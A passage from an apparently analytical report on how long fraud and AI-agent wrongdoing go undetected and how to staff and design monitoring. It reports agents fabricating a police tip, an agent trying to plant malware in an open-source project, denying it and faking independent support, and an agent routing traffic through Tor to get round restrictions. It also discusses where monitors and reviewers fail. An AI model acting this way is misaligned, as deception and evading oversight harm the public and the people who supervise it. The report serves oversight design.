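If a quarter of frauds are never detected, the median detection time is the point at which F(t) reaches two-thirds, which is a little over 18 months in the table. If more than half are never detected, there is no median. A company cannot learn which of these situations it is in from a survey of detected cases.

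The start dates are also estimates. An examiner works backwards from the discovery to the earliest suspicious entry, so a missing record or an innocent-looking first step makes the fraud seem shorter than it was.

An older study, *Insider Threat Study* (2012), reports much longer delays. Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues at CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 80 frauds in US financial services, 67 of them by insiders. On average, insiders had worked for the company for more than five years before they began the fraud, and almost 32 months then passed before anyone detected it. Audits, customer complaints or colleagues' suspicions exposed most of the frauds. The sample came largely from criminal investigations, so it probably leaves out many small frauds that employers caught early and handled themselves.

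Cummings and colleagues concluded that criminals who worked "low and slow" did more damage and escaped detection for longer. The longer-lasting half of the cases cost an average of about $479,000 each, against $383,000 for the shorter half. But this comparison doesn't measure how slowly the money was taken, and a fraud that lasts longer has more time to cause losses at any pace.

ACFE's figures don't show a simple link between how fast a fraud causes losses and how long it goes undetected. Expense fraud was among the slowest types, at about $1,900 a month, and lasted a median of 18 months. Financial statement fraud, in which someone falsifies the accounts, was the fastest, at $41,700 a month, but lasted even longer, at 24 months. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted 8 months, those by managers 14, and those by owners and executives 23, although this last group also caused the largest losses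 per month. Senior people's frauds probably last longer partly because they can override checks and explain away odd entries. An office agent has no seniority, but one that can edit the supplier directory, confirm bank details and release payments combines duties that companies usually divide among several people.

### Break-ins to computer networks

Security firms call the time an intruder spends in a network before detection *dwell time*. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the firm's 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before.

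That figure is much lower than the one for fraud, partly because many intruders reveal themselves. Victims learned of the break-in from the attackers in 14% of all cases and 44% of ransomware cases, where attackers have to make contact to demand a ransom. Another 34% of victims heard from an outside organisation, and only 52% noticed the first evidence themselves. According to an article on longform.social, the median was 9 days when the victim detected the intrusion and 25 days when an outsider did.

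Intruders who wanted to stay hidden went undetected for much longer. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had got themselves hired as remote IT staff. The IT workers are a useful comparison for agents because they used accounts that the company had given them, so a reviewer would have seen an employee logging in and doing a job.

Dwell time figures have the same blind spot as the fraud figures, and the start of an intrusion can be even harder to date. Mandiant found that intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a tool for keeping secret access to a network, lasted an average of 393 days, but companies typically keep logs for 90 days. Investigators may then have to date the intrusion from the oldest surviving entry, which makes the delay look shorter than it was.

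### XZ Utils, 2021 to 2024

XZ Utils is a free data-compression program that many Linux systems include. One unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin, had looked after it for years. Someone using the name Jia Tan gained Collin's trust and then added a backdoor, hidden code that could have let an attacker run commands on other people's servers. The sequence below relies mainly on Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

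| Date | Where | What reviewers saw | Why it seemed normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | XZ mailing list | Jia Tan offers a small settings file for text editors | Newcomers often start with minor tidying |
| November 2021 | libarchive, a separate project | Jia Tan proposes a more helpful error message, which also removes a safety measure | It reads as a small improvement for users |
| April–June 2022 | XZ mailing list | Little-known accounts complain about slow progress and call for another maintainer | Progress was slow, and Collin said so |
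| 2023 | XZ repository | Jia Tan approves changes and publishes releases | Regular contributors often become maintainers |
| July 2023 | OSS-Fuzz, Google's bug-finding service | Jia Tan asks it to turn off one feature of XZ during tests | The feature can interfere with that kind of testing |
| February 2024 | XZ repository and download files | Jia Tan adds unreadable test files and publishes a new version | A compression program needs damaged files to test against |
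| March 2024 | Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of Linux | Accounts ask them to adopt the new version | Users ask for updates all the time |

The test files contained the backdoor, and an extra script in the download files unpacked it. The script was not in the public repository, so people who reviewed changes there would not have seen it. Such downloads normally contain some files that the repository doesn't, and few people compare the two.

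Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while measuring the speed of a database. He noticed that remote logins to a test machine were using too much processing power and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ and published the finding on 29 March 2024, before the new version had reached most stable Linux systems.

The time to detection depends on which act counts as the first harmful one. Detection came 29 months after Jia Tan's first patch, almost nine months after the request to OSS-Fuzz, and five weeks after the test files arrived. The longest figure assumes that Jia Tan planned the attack from the start, which seems likely but can't be established from a patch that added an editor settings file. A company measuring the supplier fraud would also have to choose a starting point if it didn't know whether the agent had already planned the theft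 when it changed the address.

### A false tip to the police

Two agent incidents from July 2026 have fairly clear dates. In one, a Claude model sent false information to the police during a test. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases in which its models had misused websites or worked around restrictions.

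Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". The page contained no description of a suspect. The instructions forbade the model to log in, buy anything, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

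The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. Their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so no detective could question it.

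This was a single act in a single run, not distributed harm. A reviewer who compared the tip with the web page could have recognised the fabrication in a minute or two. The delay is therefore better evidence of how long a record can go unread than of how hard the harm was to see.

### An attack during a government test

The other incident happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was testing whether agents could break into simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the model developers' filters against misuse in cyberattacks. Its *Incident Report* (2026) identifies 19 actions, in 10 of 122 runs, that agents took on the live internet and that went beyond the test. Seventeen of these actions involved Claude Mythos 5.

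In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, much as Jia Tan had. It opened an account on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and proposed a change described as a fix for a crash. When someone publicly warned that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and used a second account to vouch for the code. Willison quotes a summary of its reasoning, in which it planned to delay the second comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The confirmation email in the supplier example isn't independent either.

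The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff received an alert about data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, found the malicious proposal, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The project's maintainer had refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

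The alert came from general monitoring of network traffic, not from anything designed to follow the test. The agent triggered it by using Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. If GitHub had not blocked it, the agent might not have needed Tor, and the attack could have continued without that alert. AISI acknowledges that monitoring built for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It also began checking past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, and AISI (2026) reported in October that it had since done extensive work on its monitoring.

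### What prompted each discovery

| Case | Time before discovery | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | 5 weeks from the backdoor, 29 months from the first patch | Chance, through slow logins |
| False police tip | 72 days | Reading old test logs |
| AISI's test | About 3 days | An automated alert about network traffic |

An outsider also recognised the malware in AISI's case, by reading the proposed code. Sometimes people read the records only after an outside prompt, as when Anthropic searched its old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that in the summer's incidents at several organisations "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored" (*AI agents went rogue again*).

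These cases became public because someone found them, so they can't show how often each method works. ACFE's survey has the same limitation but covers many more cases. Tips led to 43% of the discoveries, internal audits to 15% and management reviews to 13%. Automated transaction monitoring accounted for 3% at most, slightly less than accidental discovery. The frauds it caught had lasted a median of 7 months, compared with 12 for those found through tips and 24 for those that police reported to the company. Monitoring may speed up detection, but it may also catch mainly the kinds of fraud that are easy to catch early.

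### Applying these figures to agents

An agent can do so much in a day that even a short delay in detection gives it time for many actions. Jia Tan spent more than two years on an attack that resembled the one AISI's agent attempted in about a day and a half. The agent's speed may have made it easier to stop, since its accounts had no history of useful work, but an agent that already works for a company doesn't need to build up trust. At the pace of the office agent in the supplier example, an agent could take about 209,000 actions in ACFE's median of 12 months and 8,000 in Mandiant's 14 days. To save the money, someone has to detect the supplier fraud within the 17 days between the change of address and the payment, but ACFE's survey counts anything under six months as fast.

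Companies may also run many copies of the same agent. In AISI's test, one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so stopping the first run would not have ended the activity. On the other hand, more copies give people more chances to notice. If each of k copies misbehaves in the same way and has an independent chance h of discovery each week, the chance that someone discovers at least one of them that week is

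1 − (1 − h)ᵏ.

If the wrongdoing of each copy has a 1% chance of being discovered, the chance of discovering at least one case among 50 copies is 39%. This calculation assumes that the chances are independent, which they are not if all the companies use the same monitor. A discovery also helps the other companies only if the company that makes it tells them.

Agents usually leave much fuller records than people. An investigator can often read an agent's instructions and actions, and sometimes its reasoning, whereas a fraud examiner has to infer a person's intentions from documents and interviews. If the company keeps these fuller records, they should make it easier to date the start of the wrongdoing accurately. But they don't shorten the delay unless someone reads them. Anthropic, for example, had the text of the false tip throughout the 72 days.

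Tips, the most common way that fraud by people is discovered, may also be less effective at exposing wrongdoing by agents. More than half of the tips in ACFE's survey came from employees, and 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign. An agent has no lifestyle that could make its colleagues suspicious, and those colleagues may be other agents. In the attack on Hugging Face, the outside investigators found no agent that had alerted a person. Customers and suppliers, who provided about a third of the tips, can still complain when an agent harms them, but usually only after the loss.

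Early figures for how long agents' wrongdoing goes unnoticed will be short no matter how good reviewers are at catching it, because few agents have worked in offices for long. A company that started using an agent in January 2026 can't have discovered a two-year fraud by that agent by December. About 22% of the frauds in ACFE's survey lasted longer than two years, and any agent frauds that long that began in 2026 won't appear in the statistics until 2028 or later.

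## Designing monitoring around what reviewers can do

A company that uses agents now has to decide what its reviewers will look at without waiting until 2028 for statistics on how long agents' frauds last. That decision depends first on how much the reviewers can read.

### Seventy-two cases a day

Suppose a company with 100,000 agent runs a day employs four reviewers. Each of them has six hours a day for reading and spends 20 minutes on a case. Together they can read

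4 × 6 × 60 / 20 = 72 cases a day.

If one run in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor detects 90% of harmful runs, nine of the 72 cases will be real. That leaves room for 63 false alarms. With C cases a day, N runs, base rate b and detection rate d, the highest false positive rate the reviewers can cope with is

f = (C − dbN) / ((1 − b)N).

Here f is 0.063%. It would be 0.072% if no runs were harmful, so the limit is about 0.07% either way. METR's tests used 5%, about 70 times that limit.

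| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Reviewers needed to read them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 278 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 56 |
| 0.07% | 70 | 4 |

A monitor that stayed within the limit and still caught 90% of the harm would work well for reviewers, since one alert in eight would be real. But its false positive rate would be hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.07%, the company would need to see no false alarms in about 4,300 runs that it knew to be harmless. In practice, the company would probably raise the monitor's threshold until reviewers could check all the alerts in a working day, and accept that it would miss more harm. Any random samples they review also count toward the same 72 cases.

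Twenty minutes is also far too short to review the office agent's 12,000 actions, so the company needs cases that a person can finish in that time and that still contain the whole witness set.

### Reviewing a supplier instead of an action

One way to get such cases is to group actions by supplier, so that each case contains everything any agent did that concerned that supplier. If the 12,000 actions are spread evenly over 400 suppliers, each case has 30 actions, and the reviewer has 40 seconds per action.

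Reading all 400 cases would still take 133 hours, about the same as approving every action with a full log. But one reviewer now sees the change of address on day 2 and the new bank details on day 9 on the same screen. The company can also choose cases by a combination of events, such as a change to a supplier's bank details followed by a payment. If 10 of the 400 suppliers match, the reading falls to 3 hours 20 minutes.

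Elsewhere the right unit to review might be a bank account, a customer or a project. In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) similarly argues, about OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, that a reviewer could understand one agent's task but miss how a discovery in it helped other agents. Singh concludes that adding reviewers doesn't solve this unless someone uses their findings to judge the evaluation as a whole.

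The evidence for changing the unit of review from runs to supplier files is mostly indirect. Reviewers can't recognise distributed harm from separate pieces, and automated searches worked better when they compared traces than when they examined each one alone. But those searches grouped text by meaning, with mixed results, and none of the experiments described so far compared people reading supplier files with people reading runs. The company also has to pay for joined logs that include the content of each action. And it has to guess the right unit in advance, because reviewers reading one supplier's file at a time would miss any harm that links several suppliers.

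### Keeping totals for weeks

Running totals help with harm that grows gradually or that someone has split into small amounts. If an agent's spending rises by 2% a week, comparing it with a fixed baseline shows a 22% increase after ten weeks. Statisticians also use a cumulative sum, which adds up the excess over some allowance:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − a),

where xₜ is the spending in week t and a is the most the company considers normal. If spending starts at $1,000 a week, the allowance is $1,050 and the alert level is $200, the alert comes in the seventh week of increases. A monthly total per supplier would similarly catch two payments of $6,000 that avoid a $10,000 review limit.

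A company could also keep a running total of suspicious verdicts. Zhang and colleagues tried this within single runs, using an AI auditor that flagged a run after one "malicious" verdict or three "suspicious" ones. In the final test, counting suspicious verdicts added eight detections and one false alarm. In an earlier set of runs, it added two detections and five false alarms. These false alarms are consistent with weak clues building up in honest work too. Running totals of money are safer because they measure the loss directly.

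Baselines for totals need updating, because a growing business will exceed an old baseline for good reasons. But whoever resets the baseline can erase the warning. Totals also wouldn't catch the supplier fraud, which involves one normal-sized payment.

### Showing why records belong together

When a reviewer opens a case, the display should show related records side by side, with a note on how they are connected. For the supplier payment, it might show the confirmation email beside the directory entry with the note "The office agent entered this address on day 2". In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw related facts joined together approved fewer unsafe actions than those who saw the same facts in a log, although the difference could have been due to chance.

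There is more evidence on AI monitors. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether a monitor can find decisions in software work that a user should check and point to the evidence for them. Its 300 examples are split equally into three groups. For the first, the researchers removed requirements from a program's documentation. For the second, they changed how the program behaved without making its existing tests fail. The third group comes from real sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done, and the monitor sees only what happened before the objection.

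The researchers then tested whether rearranging the material helped. Their software gives every piece of evidence an identifier and a source location. In records of agent sessions, it groups the pieces into units, each containing a demand, an action and a response, then groups those units by task. It uses fixed rules rather than an AI model, so a reader can trace each entry back to the original record.

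In the real sessions, all eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence more often when reading the rearranged version. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 48% to 60%, and the best models reached 61%. Three models averaged 67% on the shortest third of the original records and 42% on the longest third. Rearranging the longest third added 11 points. These records averaged about 54,000 tokens, while the office agent's trace has over a million. Finding the evidence didn't guarantee understanding it, since one of the GPT-5.6 models cited correct evidence more often but described the decisions slightly less accurately.

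Sun and colleagues also added the method to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, for five research tasks. In one task, a check of an online connection had passed only because the software reused a saved response. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the added review and in none without it. The researchers adapted the tasks from known problems, so the results show that the method can work but not how often it does.

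None of this measured whether people made better decisions. The real sessions also leave out any decisions that users never noticed, which matter most for distributed harm. In the tests by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a clearer interface made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. A reviewer who sees a well-explained link may likewise not look for one that the software missed.

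### Removing the agent's ability to finish

The supplier fraud requires permission to edit the directory, accept bank details and release payments. If the office agent can't edit contacts, it can't add a false contact to confirm the false bank details. This blocks the fraud without relying on reviewers to notice it, which is a big advantage. The drawback is that someone else has to update the directory, and avoiding that work may have been one of the reasons for using an agent.

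Dividing the work among several agents costs less but gives weaker protection. If a forged email persuaded a directory agent to change the address, a separate payments agent would accept the confirmation as genuine. Zhang and colleagues simulated something similar with a team of security agents. A phishing email misled the agent that sorted alerts, and another agent then added the sender to a list of trusted addresses, because each agent relied on what the previous one had told it. Agents can also cooperate deliberately, as OpenAI's did through their message board. The company's rule would therefore have to forbid confirmation through a contact that *any* agent had supplied.

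A narrower rule could block the suspicious combination without changing the agent's permissions. For example, the payment system could refuse any change of bank details confirmed from an address entered in the past 30 days. It would have refused the change on day 9, when the address was seven days old. If the company changes 500 supplier addresses a year, and one in 50 of those suppliers really does change its bank soon afterwards, staff would have to make ten phone calls a year to confirm the real changes. An attacker who knew about the rule could wait 31 days, so it works best alongside other checks.

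Separation of duties is an old accounting control, and the logical case for it is strong. There is much less evidence about how well it works between agents, particularly if they all use the same model and can be deceived in the same way.

### Saving approval for what nobody can undo

People who see too many confirmation prompts stop reading them, so some practitioners want to limit the number. tianpan.co's *When the Agent Asks Forgiveness Instead of Permission* (2026) proposes a "confirmation budget" of perhaps two prompts per session, reserved for irreversible actions and actions where the agent has low confidence. This suggestion comes from experience and isn't backed by a test. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports that lists of permitted commands and sealed-off environments already cover many of its agents' actions, so only a small share need review even by an automated classifier.

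How many prompts remain depends on what counts as irreversible. If 0.8% of its actions were irreversible, as Anthropic estimated across its customers' agents, the office agent would need fewer than five approvals a day. The share may be much higher in back-office work. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) simulated an online retailer and treated refunds, cancellations, emails, stock adjustments and declaring a task finished as irreversible. An average run had 17 such actions, and failed runs averaged 66 steps, so roughly one step in four would need approval. At that rate, the office agent would generate about 3,000 prompts, or nearly 150 a day, and the company would have the same problem as before. It would have to rank irreversible actions by how much harm they could do and let most emails go out without approval.

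In the supplier example, the payment on day 19 would rank high on any such list. An approval prompt that shows the linked records from days 2, 9 and 16 is most useful at that point, because the evidence is complete by then.

### Giving each alert an owner

An alert helps only if the person who receives it is able and willing to stop the work. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to the right test and advised that the test could continue. A month later, staff at the UK's AI Security Institute stopped all their runs within an hour of an alert.

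Singh argues that different teams see the same activity as different problems. A researcher sees odd behaviour in a transcript, a security tool flags suspicious credentials, and an operator deals with a broken service. Repairing the service can then seem like enough reason to carry on. Singh compares this with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which repeatedly judging a fault to be manageable made further faults easier to accept. Singh proposes a safety team that examines the other teams' findings before work resumes, can refuse permission to restart, and records its reasons. OpenAI says it is clarifying who can stop its evaluations and who can authorise them to resume.

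IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives a useful standard of proof for smaller companies. They should be able to name the reviewer and show which decisions that person can make, which events require intervention and how to escalate a problem. An organisational chart isn't enough. Passi and Singh would also require that the reviewer be able to revoke an agent's credentials, inspect its traces and contest its output before anyone relies on it.

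The owner also needs to know when stopping is worth it. If p is the chance that the alert is real, L the loss that a stop would prevent and K the cost of a needless stop, the owner should stop the work when

pL > (1 − p)K.

With nine real cases among 72 alerts, the probability p that an alert is real is 1/8, so stopping the agent makes sense if the loss from a real case would be more than seven times the harm from a needless pause. Holding a supplier payment for an hour does almost no harm, so the owner can do it often. Halting an agent that schedules hospital staff could do much more. Most stops will be needless at this precision, so a company that punishes needless stops will teach owners not to stop agents.

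The evidence for clear ownership comes mainly from incidents, which show a great deal about how authority fails but can't show how much harm a named owner would prevent elsewhere.

### Dividing the reading with AI

AI models can do much of the reading, but their error rates still determine how much is left for people. Zhang and colleagues built a monitor with two stages. Simple rules select pending actions, and an AI auditor checks those actions before they happen. Some rules detect a sequence, such as an agent reading sensitive data and later sending data out. Claude Sonnet 5.5, the model used as the auditor, also improved the rules by analyzing harmful runs the system had missed and harmless runs it had flagged.

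| Actions the AI audits | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 |
| Those chosen by the initial rules | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 |
| Those chosen by the improved rules | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 |

The improved rules cut the amount of text the auditor processed by 69% and halved the false alarms, but they also caused it to miss some harm. In 14 of the 59 harmful runs that the system caught, the auditing model had refused to process the trace, and the researchers counted the refusal as a detection. Without those refusals, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. Treating a refusal as an alarm is a sensible precaution, but it gives the reviewer no explanation to start from.

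A false positive rate of 5.9% would produce about 5,900 false alarms in 100,000 runs, 82 times as many cases as the four reviewers can read. That rate is estimated from only four false alarms in 68 harmless runs, so the true rate could be quite different, but it would be very surprising if it were 0.07%, the rate at which the reviewers could read every false alarm. Another problem is that the auditor receives only an agent's most recent records. The office agent takes around 4,000 actions between the change of address and the new bank details, so a sequence rule might connect the two and still pass the auditor a history that doesn't include the change of address.

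AI supervisors can also correct an agent without waiting for a person. To measure this, Canale and Soulis restored a recorded run to the moment before a chosen action aₜ, substituted another action a′, and let the agent continue. They did this five times and compared the results with five continuations from the original action. If Y is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

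repair = average Y after a′ − average Y after aₜ.

The subtraction matters because agents sometimes recover on a second attempt without help. Grok 4.7 had the best correction score, 51.3 percentage points, among 13 models that were given complete failed runs and told the runs had failed. The differences between models were too small to rank them reliably.

Five models then supervised 87 runs live, 62 of which were heading for failure. Each supervisor could intervene once, before an irreversible action, without knowing how the run would end. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, raised the success rate of the failing runs by 45.5 points. GPT-6.1 Sol raised it by 30.6 points, although it had scored 45.2 on the same runs when it reviewed them afterwards. It often intervened early and made the agent read another document, but the agent could still make the same mistake later. A company that chose its live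 supervisor by how well it explained past incidents could therefore choose badly.

The supervisors also stepped in on 1 to 8 of the 25 runs that were going well. Human reviewers would not have time to read false alarms at that rate, but automatic correction could tolerate them because the agent usually finished the task anyway. However, the simulated agents were making honest mistakes, and an agent trying to steal might ignore the correction or find another method.

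Investigation is harder for models than correction. In another 2026 test, researchers gave twelve models the logs of a wiki that OpenAI agents had used as a message board and asked them to work out what had happened. The researchers compared the models' answers with 38 findings from a human-written report, all of which the logs could support. The best models covered about half of them. More time usually helped. GPT-5.6 Sol's overall score, which also reflected the quality of its summary, rose from 29% with ten minutes to 49% with two hours.

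OpenAI's models were less likely than others to conclude that the agents came from an AI company. This remained true when the researchers changed the names in the logs to Anthropic's, so a bias toward their own developer doesn't explain it. A company that used several models from one developer could still get the same omission from all of them. The scores have limits because another AI model assigned them and models got no credit for true findings that the human investigators had missed. Even so, a report that covers half of the findings is useful as a first draft for a person to check, but it is a poor basis for closing a case.

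### How much to ask of people

Passi and Singh, writing for the research institute Data & Society, object that developers and policymakers treat the user as the safety mechanism, offering a pause button or an approval prompt but not the knowledge, time or authority to use it well. They argue that the user then takes the blame when something goes wrong, and they borrow the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

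They hold that human oversight "will always be necessary" because agents will keep failing in ordinary ways. Developers should make an agent's work easier to inspect, and the organisations that deploy agents should provide trained staff who have time set aside for review.

The main evidence is fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents. In one task, an agent had to calculate the average speed of a group of fruit flies. It used a single fly to represent the group, and by luck the result was close enough to pass. The researchers found the error only by examining how the agent had reached its answer. They recognised it because they knew the lab averaged each fly's speed separately and then combined the results.

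The laboratory also provides an example of what the paper calls selective transparency, which means showing people the few signs that matter instead of the whole log. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so a researcher can tell from a graph of both whether the analysis has gone badly wrong. But the graph can still look fine when every label is off by one video frame. The chosen signs reveal only errors that somebody anticipated, so a display for supplier payments would have to include who entered the contact address.

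The fieldwork covers one team whose job was to find agents' mistakes, so it can't show how often ordinary users would find them. But it does explain why others want to keep human judgement even if AI reviewers become much better. An AI reviewer might accept the single-fly shortcut for the same reason the agent took it. Similarly, the AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation tended to adopt the agents' point of view.

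The strongest counterargument is that people do badly at their current task. Anthropic's classifier blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than its human testers did, so someone who cares only about stopping such commands should prefer the classifier. But the danger of those commands was visible in a single request, so the result is weak evidence of how well people or the classifier would judge whether a supplier's explanation is plausible or a method is acceptable in a particular field.

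The staffing example favours Passi and Singh's choice of means. Four people can't be the safety mechanism for 100,000 runs, however conscientious they are. They can decide 72 well-prepared cases, and the record of AI reviewers so far is a good reason to leave those decisions to people. The proposal's weak point is funding, because review time is expensive, its benefits are hard to see, and a company can always add another approval button and consider that enough.

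### What EU law requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act requires logging and human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. An agent that pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk.

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The Act doesn't require a shared identifier across services, so a company could comply and still be unable to follow an agent from the company's directory to its payment system.

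The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, watch for anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which is hard to design for, given the evidence that training and instructions don't prevent it. With some exceptions, two people must confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. The article sets no minimum number of reviewers for other systems, and no review time per case for any system.

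The organisation that uses the system also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk as defined in the Act, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

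None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the law firm Cooley, it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

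The six-month minimum for logs is short for slow wrongdoing. About two-thirds of the detected frauds in ACFE's survey had lasted longer than that.

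## Testing whether reviewers would notice

A company that keeps its logs for years and names an owner for every alert may still not know whether its reviewers would notice the supplier fraud. It can test this directly with a similar *seeded case*, a known harmful case that testers place among real work to see whether reviewers find it.

OpenAI and Anthropic already do part of this by writing transcripts of harmful agent behaviour and checking whether their monitors flag them. But *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a report from the AI policy research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts, not how often the transcripts get through later filters and reach a person. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged everything employees had flagged independently, which means little if employees notice only blatant cases.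 GovAI wants companies to publish the share of planted attacks that reach human review, the share that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people review about 50. If people chose at random, they would read one in 2,000 of the harmful transcripts that the monitors had flagged. AI agents often screen the flagged transcripts first, which presumably makes people more likely to read the harmful ones, but a monitor's detection rate doesn't show how much more likely.

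### What to measure

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Detection rate per case | Harmful cases that someone recognised, divided by all harmful cases in the test |
| Time to detection | Time from the first harmful act until someone recognises the case |
| Reviewer hours per case found | All hours spent on review, divided by harmful cases found |
| False alarms acted on | Harmless cases that a reviewer stopped or escalated, divided by all harmless cases reviewed |
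| Correct alerts dismissed | Harmful cases that a reviewer cleared, divided by all harmful cases flagged and reviewed |

The detection rate has to count cases, not actions. Suppose a test contains ten frauds of four actions each, and two teams of reviewers each flag 20 of the 40 actions. Both teams have a per-action rate of 50%, but one flagged every action in five of the frauds, while the other flagged two actions in each of the ten and may not have understood any of the frauds.

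Time to detection is misleading if it leaves out the cases nobody found. A team that finds only one fraud in ten, but finds it within a day, would look fast. In the supplier example, a better figure is the share of cases that reviewers recognise within 17 days, before the money is sent.

Hours per case found depends on the base rate, so adding seeded cases makes review look more efficient than it is. A company should calculate this figure from real cases only. It should also look at the last two measures together, because reviewers can avoid dismissing correct alerts by escalating everything.

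### Running a seeded test

The first step is to write the test cases. For research on catching malicious employees, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues scripted theirs as episodes of a fictional crime series (*Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, 2014). They then chose real computer users whose work resembled the characters' and blended the fictional activity into those users' records. A company could similarly pick a supplier with an ordinary history and script a change of address for the first week, a confirmation email for the second and a payment for the third. If the pieces aren't spread across different services and weeks, they will be easier to spot than the harm the test is meant to represent.

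*Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, by Young, Memory and colleagues, describes a large test of this kind. An independent team added 27 insider threat cases to eight months of real activity by 5,500 users at a large corporation, including their email, files, messages and web use. The team had no detailed knowledge of the detectors, and the people who built the detectors didn't know what the cases were, so neither group could tailor its work to the other's.

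That test covered only automated detectors, and each case had to fit within a calendar month. It also scored single days of one user's activity instead of whole cases. The combined detector scored between 0.72 and 0.90 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. At 0.90, a harmful day still ranks below a tenth of the harmless days on average. If 5,500 people each work 20 days a month, about 11,000 harmless days rank above it. An analyst might still find the case if one of its days ranked near the top, but scores for single days don't show how often that happens.

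Each harmful case also needs a harmless look-alike. For the supplier payment, this could be the same four entries, except that the supplier's account manager entered the new address. A reviewer who stops both payments may distrust all changes to bank details and not have noticed who supplied the contact.

Testers can write the entries into the joined record themselves or have a test agent carry out the actions in the real services. Writing entries is simpler and safer, but it doesn't test the logging and joining. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, tests the whole process. In 2023 its staff broke into the network of a large federal organisation, having told a few trusted contacts but not the network's defenders. The defenders noticed nothing during the first phase, which lasted about five months, even though CISA's staff eventually switched to less sophisticated methods to attract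 attention.

CISA left the logs intact so that the organisation could investigate afterwards. It found that the organisation had not collected, kept or analysed its logs effectively, that bureaucracy and divided teams had held the defenders back, and that detection relied too much on known signs of attack. A test that only handed reviewers a file would have missed the problems with collecting logs. This was one organisation facing a skilled attack, so the result is weak evidence of how often others would fail.

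Reviewers should agree to testing in advance but not know when test cases will arrive. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes a hospital study that offers a model. Fourteen radiologists gave written consent, and the researchers then slipped 100 old mammograms with fictitious names into their normal work. A radiologist learned that a case was a test only when trying to file an abnormal report on it. None of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case.

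The researchers also kept the test results out of the official records. In the supplier test, the payment could go to an account the company controls, and the testers would restore the directory entry afterwards. Someone who knows about the test has to be on call throughout, because a reviewer who catches the fraud may halt the agent or phone the police.

Finally, the testers record where they lost each case. The numbers here are invented, for a test with 40 harmful cases:

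| Where the case was lost | How the testers can tell | Lost | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not logged | A service has no usable entry for one of the steps | 2 | 38 |
| Not joined | The entries exist, but nothing connects them | 8 | 30 |
| Not selected | No rule or sample sent the case to a person | 15 | 15 |
| Read but not linked | A reviewer opened the case and cleared it | 6 | 9 |
| Recognised but not acted on | The reviewer's notes describe the problem, but the payment went out | 1 | 8 |

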